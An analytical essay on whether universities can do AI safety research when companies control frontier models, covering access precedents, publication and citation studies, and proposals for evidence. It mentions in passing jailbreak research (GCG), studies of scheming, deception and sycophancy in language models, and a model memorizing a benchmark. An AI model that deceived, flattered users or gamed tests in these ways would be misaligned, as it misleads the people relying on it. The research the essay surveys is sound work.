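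Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project and wrote a commentary for *Science*. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, the interviewer quotes his conclusion that the work was rigorous and trustworthy, but was "independence by permission" and no model for the future. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech* (2023) adds that the academics declined to become temporary Meta employees because they wanted to stay independent, so they couldn't see the raw data. AI safety researchers face much the same choice between joining a company and working with what it releases.

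Meta seems to have behaved fairly well by the usual standards. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the company provided virtually all the data the researchers asked for and didn't try to influence their work. The academics also had the final say over the papers' conclusions. Wagner was concerned about Meta's influence over which papers were finished first. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters*, Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no large effects and pushed to finish those papers first. Meta would then benefit from reassuring early headlines without anyone having to change a result.

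When the papers appeared, Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, cited them as further evidence that the key features of the company's platforms don't by themselves cause harmful polarization. Some of the academics publicly disagreed with his reading, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. A three-month experiment can't show what more than a decade of Facebook has done to a country, and switching some users' feeds doesn't change what their friends see.

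A second dispute concerned the experiment in one of the *Science* papers, which compared users who saw posts in chronological order with users who kept Facebook's normal algorithm. In 2024 a group led from the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed out that the algorithm had not been normal, because Meta had made 63 emergency changes to it around the election. The group estimated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by about a quarter.

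Suppose, for illustration, that unreliable sources make up 4% of the usual algorithm's feed, 3% of the emergency version's, and 3.5% of a chronological feed. An experiment during the emergency would find that the algorithm shows people less misinformation than the chronological feed does, although in ordinary months it shows them more. The original team stood by its findings, and this problem affects the findings about what people saw more than those about whether it changed their attitudes. Meta had announced some emergency measures in 2020, but outsiders had no complete record of what it changed and when. AI researchers have the same difficulty when a company updates a model partway through a study.

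Some researchers have run experiments on social media without the platforms' help. Giglietto's *Platform-independent experiments on social media* summarizes one in which 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, installed a browser extension. For ten days, the extension used a language model to find hostile political posts and rerank them in the users' feeds. The company couldn't veto the study, but the researchers could change only what volunteers saw in their own browsers.

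#### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU has turned part of this favor into a right. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator, usually Ireland's, because most of the large platforms have their European headquarters there. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.

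The platform has 15 days to object, and it can do so only by claiming that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative, and the regulator then decides. Companies that break the law risk fines of up to 6% of their worldwide revenue. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a separate part of Article 40 covers.

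The procedure for non-public data took effect only in October 2025. The research has to concern risks within the EU, so a study of an American election wouldn't qualify. Article 40 also covers only data, not experiments, so a regulator couldn't use it to make Meta switch thousands of people to another feed. Meta did that for the 2020 team as a favor, and researchers can't count on a company doing so again.

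### How well each precedent fits AI

Particle physics is the most encouraging precedent but probably the least similar. Fermilab had nothing to sell, so research findings couldn't hurt it commercially, whereas frontier developers earn their money from the systems that safety researchers examine for faults. Physicists also used their shared instrument to study nature, while AI safety researchers study the model itself. The closest equivalent in AI would be a frontier model that a public laboratory trained and owned. Parts of the procedure could still work for AI, such as having an outside committee judge proposals. The independent mediator that Harrington and Vermeulen proposed for structured access would have a similar role.

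Cryptography shows that academics can flourish without access to the leading instruments if their work requires mainly mathematics. This fits theoretical research, such as the work on debate, but fits research on particular models poorly, since nobody can derive the weights of GPT-6 Astra from mathematics alone. DES was also far more open than a closed model. Its designers published the complete algorithm and withheld only the reasons for its design, much as a company might release a model's weights but not its training data. If the government had also kept the algorithm secret, outsiders would have found it much harder to judge its strength.

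The NSA had a stake in the outcome because weaker codes made its job easier, so public ownership alone does not guarantee that an instrument's holder will welcome outside research. But the law was largely on the academics' side, and they had no obligations to the agency. By contrast, a researcher who publishes an attack on a closed model has agreed to its developer's terms and depends on that developer for the next experiment.

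MOSIS is a good precedent for sharing costs, and the National Deep Inference Fabric does something similar for open-weight models. But MOSIS worked because chip companies were willing to sell their services and indifferent to the results. A broker could buy API credits for a hundred university groups but not access to a closed model's activations if that access isn't for sale.

Social media research is the closest parallel to AI safety research, because a company holds the object of study, profits from it and has reason to fear the findings. Twitter's most generous free access lasted about two years, and OpenAI similarly withdrew access to log-probabilities and fine-tuning. The arrangements for outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are more like the Meta project than access under Article 40. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, which offers some protection, but it chose METR and set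 the terms. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails on this point, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisor.

The EU's AI Act gives some outsiders access that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts, who might include professors, to do the work. But the Commission decides what to investigate, and the act has no counterpart to Article 40 of the Digital Services Act that would let a university group apply for access to a model to pursue its own research question.

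## Division of labor or marginalization: the arguments and the evidence

Hardly anyone disputes that companies hold the strongest models and decide which outsiders may study them, but people disagree about how much this harms safety research and what universities should do about it.

### Four views of the universities' position

Some academics think universities should leave building frontier models to companies and do the work that companies do badly. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, want universities to judge the quality of research, record where data and results came from, and audit the models that scientists use. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part 3* argues that regulators and the public won't trust evaluation frameworks written by the developers of the systems being tested. It adds that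 only a few large companies can pay for research that takes a decade. Universities have already done some of this work with little access. They built SWE-bench and helped develop the GCG jailbreak without seeing inside any closed model.

Others fear that universities will end up commenting on products they can't inspect. An outside group can report that a model gave a dangerous answer, but it can't find out why, and the company can reply that it has since changed the model. Strauss, Moure and colleagues argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that companies' exclusive hold on data makes it "nearly impossible" to verify their safety claims independently. Frazier and Chandar worry that the expertise needed to govern AI will move into the companies. Chesterman and Loy partly share this fear and warn that universities could become "mere consumers of systems designed elsewhere".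 Even governments need permission to get access. According to Kelly, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 at its release.

In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the leaders of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI call for universities to build more of their own systems. They propose open models and data, and research centers on several continents that share computing power and professional engineers. If public institutions trained a frontier model, safety researchers could choose its training data, save every checkpoint and run any test they liked. But ten months earlier, Klyman and colleagues wrote in a brief from the same institute that no university could build a frontier system on par with industry, and that companies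 had more than 1,000 times as much computing power.

Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, propose new nonprofit institutions instead, with permanent support from governments, companies and philanthropists. These would do frontier research and train people to advise policymakers, but would not have to release their weights. Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that the frontier companies arguably began with similar aims, then took on for-profit structures to pay for their research. They hope that permanent public support would keep the new institutions from doing the same.

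A fourth view is that academics exaggerate what they have lost. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, and company researchers may have less access than outsiders imagine. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that some company employees say they have little more access than academics do. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that "academia is not hurting for students".

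Recent hiring figures also suggest that young researchers have not given up on universities. Robbins reports in *Universities would prefer not to* that industry's share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada fell from a peak of 77% in 2022 to 62.75%, while academia's rose to 31.59%. Stanford's AI Index put industry's 2022 share at 70.7%, so the two series probably count graduates differently. Neither shows how many of the new academics work on safety.

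The claim about company staff is harder to assess. Access inside companies may vary widely, but in the papers that Bucknall and Trager collected in 2023, company researchers had a large advantage on average.

### What the two sides publish

Strauss and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the two sides' published work. They collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and at six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington. Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so the team added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

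| | Six universities | Five companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 | 1,178 |
| Other generative AI papers | 6,104 | 2,157 | 8,261 |
| All papers | 6,899 | 2,540 | 9,439 |

Strauss and colleagues label the middle row "All Generative AI", but their stated total of 9,439 papers adds up only if that row excludes the safety papers. The universities published about twice as many safety papers as the companies, but safety made up a slightly larger share of the companies' output (15% against 12%).

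For most of the analysis, the team divided each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations. This reduces the number of safety papers to 438 for the universities and 255 for the companies.

Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI papers, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. After adjusting for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had about a 9% chance of being in the most-cited 1%, compared with no more than about 2% for a university paper.

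A few highly cited papers can dominate such totals. The data omit the about 13,000 citations of a 2022 OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700. The team also didn't collect papers from Meta's website. Both omissions make the companies' lead look smaller than it was.

#### How the team sorted the papers

The researchers first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "control", "evaluation" and "bias", which removed about half the papers. They then had an OpenAI model decide which of the rest were about safety and reliability, which removed about two thirds of the remainder. The same model sorted the papers that were left into eight categories. The paper calls this model o3-mini in some places and GPT-4o-mini or o4-mini in others, so anyone repeating the work would have to guess which to use.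 It does not report how often the model's labels agreed with human ones.

Allowing only one category per paper also hid some research. Several papers on sycophancy and persuasion ended up under "alignment", for example, which made the category for risks after release look emptier than it was. To correct for this, the team ran separate keyword searches for eight high-risk subjects. These counts are adjusted for authorship:

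| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Company safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Universities also published about six times as many papers on medical uses as companies did, compared with 2.3 times as many overall. The two groups published nearly equal numbers of papers on hallucinations and other errors.

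But universities did little work on these subjects either. The eight together made up only 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. These shares are probably too low, because the searches were narrow. The medical search used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would have missed a paper on diagnosing cancer that contained none of them.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts the risk of human extinction ahead of present harms. Their counts can't separate these causes from ordinary scientific interest. The counts also can't show what happened after March 2025, when OpenAI closed fine-tuning and companies restricted their strongest models. The sample leaves out Oxford, Toronto, Montreal, ETH Zurich and every nonprofit.

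### Safety papers at ten conferences

A newer study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), covers more institutions and a longer period. It examined 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). In 2025 they outnumbered papers on AI ethics for the first time.

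The counts include authors from all employers, so they don't show how much of the growth came from universities. But publication didn't stall as companies closed their models. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 761 of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years. Red-teaming had 422 and alignment training had 398. Universities can do all three with open-weight models, and they can also do red-teaming through an API.

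Only 28 papers dealt mainly with any of the subjects that worry frontier developers most: AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks. The low count reflects where researchers publish as well as what they study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that no peer-reviewed conference covers only AI safety, and that the newest work often appears as preprints and blog posts. They had to search the output of 35 safety labs and individual researchers to collect enough of it.

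Closed weights also can't explain some of the gaps in safety research. Silva found that only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. A university could test a model for racial bias with an ordinary API account. Silva acknowledges that part of the gap comes from the study's definitions, which usually classify social bias as ethics rather than safety. But none of the 91 safety papers on harmful or untrustworthy behavior, a category that includes biased outputs, made race a substantial topic.

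Silva also used language models to classify the papers, and tested the results more thoroughly than Strauss and colleagues did. A second model's decisions on whether to keep a paper matched the first's in 98% of cases. Their results matched less often on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, which affects the exact totals. Safety's share rose in much the same way with or without that step, so there is little doubt that it grew.

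### Why these counts don't measure influence

A citation shows that one researcher mentioned another's work, but the engineers who change a company's product rarely write papers about it, and a company can act on a result without saying so. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the reports that companies publish about their models' capabilities and safety, so a university's test could appear in every company's system cards without adding to its measured influence in this study.

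Researchers also cite papers for reasons that have little to do with their effect on products. Hundreds of papers mention the GCG jailbreak partly because it became the standard baseline. Researchers also often cite the best-known use of an idea rather than its source. Strauss and colleagues note that academics often establish a basic concept that companies later apply and refine.

The companies' fame may account for some of their lead. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier study of general AI research that found papers involving companies drew more citations and online attention than purely academic ones. The companies' papers may be better on average, but people also have more reason to read about a product they use. Citation totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

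### Three results that changed what companies did

The influence of university research is easier to see in individual cases. SWE-bench, from Princeton and Chicago, became one of the tests that OpenAI used to judge risk, and companies reported scores on the corrected version for more than a year. The test clearly affected what OpenAI measured and published, but it isn't known whether a score ever delayed a release or led the company to add a safeguard.

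The attack that revealed models' hidden widths led OpenAI and Google to change their APIs. Universities deserve only part of the credit, because Carlini and several of his co-authors worked at Google DeepMind. The University of Southern California team independently found much the same method, so academics could have found the flaw without Google's help. The fix also removed a tool that other researchers could have used to detect changes in closed models.

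Longpre and colleagues' safe harbor proposal, most of whose authors were academics, changed OpenAI's policy. This is the clearest of the three cases because the company extended its safe harbor in response to a draft, before the proposal came out.

These cases suggest that a company will act on outside work when doing so protects its product or requires little sacrifice. They are the best-documented examples, so they can't show how often companies ignore academics. None of them required a company to give universities more access to its models.

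### What universities can't study: how people use the products

Academics have little chance of studying how closed models affect their users. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to be friendlier, and lonely users begin to rely on it instead of their friends. An academic with an API account could show that the new version flatters people more. But to find out whether it changed users' lives, the academic would need to follow the same people before and after the update and compare them with similar users who didn't receive it. Only the company can see all of its users' conversations and control who gets which version.

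Strauss and colleagues found no papers in their sample on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued Character.AI over teenagers who allegedly harmed themselves after becoming attached to its bots. Companies keep the relevant conversation logs, incident reports and internal measurements, and they have reason not to share them, since the logs might reveal harms that could support a lawsuit. Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study conversations while protecting privacy, but it did not cover business traffic through the API when Strauss and colleagues wrote.

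The records available to outsiders are much weaker. Researchers have used public collections of chatbot conversations, which Strauss and colleagues describe as old or too heavily aggregated. The people in these collections may not resemble ordinary users, and a conversation log doesn't show what a person did afterwards. Academics can recruit volunteers and follow them, but recruiting enough to detect a harm that affects one user in 10,000 would be expensive.

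Strauss and colleagues propose a system of graded access, modeled partly on the reporting of financial trades. Companies would provide privacy-protected event logs, records of how their systems operated, and details of each model version. Academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Adding noise to the logs to protect privacy can hide rare harms, much as it made the figures for little-seen links useless in Facebook's data.

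Organizations other than the developers hold some of this data. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a software company employee, argues that much safety work belongs in the hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI. Under the EU's AI Act, businesses that use AI for high-risk purposes such as credit scoring will have to monitor their systems and keep logs once those rules apply. A university could study a hospital's model with the hospital's agreement, even if the developer refused to cooperate. This would help researchers study medical mistakes, but not the private conversations people have with general chatbots. The essay also concedes that research on models' internals depends on resources that developers mostly hold.

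### Whether company researchers can publish bad news

Companies can study both their models' internals and their users, but outsiders may never hear what the companies learn. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than scientific quality. The employee said this discouraged researchers from starting projects they might not be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides.

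These are anonymous accounts from one company, and former employees may have grievances, but the accounts fit other reports. According to Stanford HAI, Google DeepMind introduced six-month embargoes and stricter internal review of papers to protect its competitive position. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from commercial pressure, but thought that staying insulated would probably be harder now.

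Companies do publish findings that embarrass them. OpenAI reported that its own models had memorized parts of SWE-bench, and Anthropic has published several papers on sycophancy and deception in language models. So reviewers approve some bad news, but nobody outside the companies can count the papers they blocked. The self-censorship that the former employee described would be even harder to detect, since it leaves no rejected paper.

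The best argument for keeping safety research in universities is that professors can publish work based on public models without a company's approval. Even tenured professors still face some pressure, though, because they may want a grant, a job for a student or continued access to an API.

### How much delay peer review causes

Academic publishing is often too slow to influence a decision about a current model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Some safety researchers who expect very powerful AI within a few years therefore see writing papers as a poor use of time. Most machine learning researchers avoid part of the delay by posting preprints, which let others read and use a result long before a conference accepts it.

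Much of the delay has causes other than review. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 publications and found that the newest model named in each was typically about nine months old at publication. Removing a three-month review would still leave a typical study about six months behind. Older results can still be useful, since a careful study of how people reacted to GPT-4 remains valid for GPT-4. They mislead when researchers write as if they had tested current AI.

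In medicine the delay is longer. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the newest model family in a study was on average about a year and a half old by mid-2026, and that this lag was growing. Randomized studies lagged more than other designs. The paper attributes the differences between designs to which systems researchers tested, not to how long the research took.

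Many academics also seem to test weaker models than they need to. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras (2026) searched for studies that evaluated language models in applied fields between 2022 and early 2026. Among the 12,668 papers in the main comparison, the median paper tested models that scored 10.45 points lower on Epoch AI's capability index than the best available at the time of evaluation. In May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only 8 points. The figures cover different periods, but they suggest that closed weights are only part of the problem, and that habit, cost or unfamiliarity with newer models also holds academics back. About half of the abstracts Gringras examined also presented their conclusions as being about "AI" in general.

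Peer review does give a study readers from outside its authors' circle, and safety research may need them. Transformer reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the main academic conferences. It also describes a critique warning that the small, overlapping group of authors who study scheming AI could be too ready to interpret a model's behavior as rebellious. But conference reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and many now have ChatGPT do the reviewing.

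Work can get outside scrutiny without going through a conference. Academics outside the original team could repair the first proof of prover-estimator debate because a proof contains everything needed to check it. A reviewer of an experiment on a closed model can question the reasoning but usually can't repeat the experiment.

### Did nonprofits fill the gap?

Transformer argues that companies and nonprofits increasingly do the safety work that universities might have done, because they have more money and can move faster. The best evidence is who gets access. Anthropic and OpenAI have named nonprofits among their evaluators but no university.

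Nonprofits did not necessarily replace universities. Few university groups ever tested unreleased models, so METR's work in that area was new rather than taken over from them. The evaluators also still rely on universities for many of their tools and staff. Neither Strauss and colleagues nor Silva counted nonprofit papers separately, and Transformer's article gives no figures for how much research has moved. The article's claim is convincing for testing before release, but much less so for theory or interpretability.

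Nonprofits have problems with independence too. Many depend on a small group of donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible. Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to work on advanced AI, including work at universities. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and others came from organizations close to its donors. Transformer found that people generally handled these connections in good faith, but that the connections still created the appearance of conflicts of interest. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

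Universities have more varied funding and staff than METR, so they are less likely to depend on one group's opinion of which risks matter. Neither can fully replace the other, because METR can see things that professors can't, and professors can disagree with METR's donors without risking their own funding.

### What evidence would settle the disagreements

The dispute over open-weight models is mainly about whether findings on them hold for closed ones. So far the evidence is mixed, since emergent misalignment appeared in both kinds of model, while GCG worked on some models and failed on others. A company could do much to resolve this by repeating published experiments on its own closed models. Academics would choose 20 findings in advance, and the company would report all 20 results. If 18 held, universities would have lost much less than they fear, but if only eight did, research on open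 models would be a poor guide to the products most people use.

To find out how limited company researchers' access is, someone could repeat Bucknall and Trager's count for papers written in 2026, and confidentially survey safety staff on whether they had been able to inspect the activations of their company's best model in the past month. If many had not, universities' disadvantage would be smaller than it appears, but company safety teams' lack of access would itself be worrying.

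Supporters of a division of labor assume that companies fix the faults that outsiders find. Companies could let others check this by publishing a record of each fault that researchers reported, when they received the report and what they changed. They would also have to keep the old version of the model available long enough for someone else to test both versions. If companies repaired most serious faults within weeks, universities could have considerable influence without seeing the weights. A long list of unanswered reports would support the view that academics only provide commentary.

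The effect of publication review is harder to measure because it concerns work that outsiders never see. Medical researchers partly solve this problem by registering clinical trials before they know the results. If companies registered their safety studies with an outside body, that body could count how many were never published and check whether those had worse findings than the rest. Evaluators inside the companies might check that the register was complete. The register would not include projects that researchers were too discouraged to begin.

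The case for a public frontier model depends on how many important safety questions require control over the training of a very large model. Researchers can start to find out cheaply with OLMo, because they have its data and checkpoints as well as its weights. If they make discoveries with OLMo that they could not have made with weights alone, and those discoveries seem to depend on scale, a larger public model would be easier to justify. Transformer estimates that training a frontier model in 2025 takes more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars. A public laboratory would have to spend at least that much again every year or two to keep up. The same money could let hundreds of university groups study the best open-weight models that companies have already trained.
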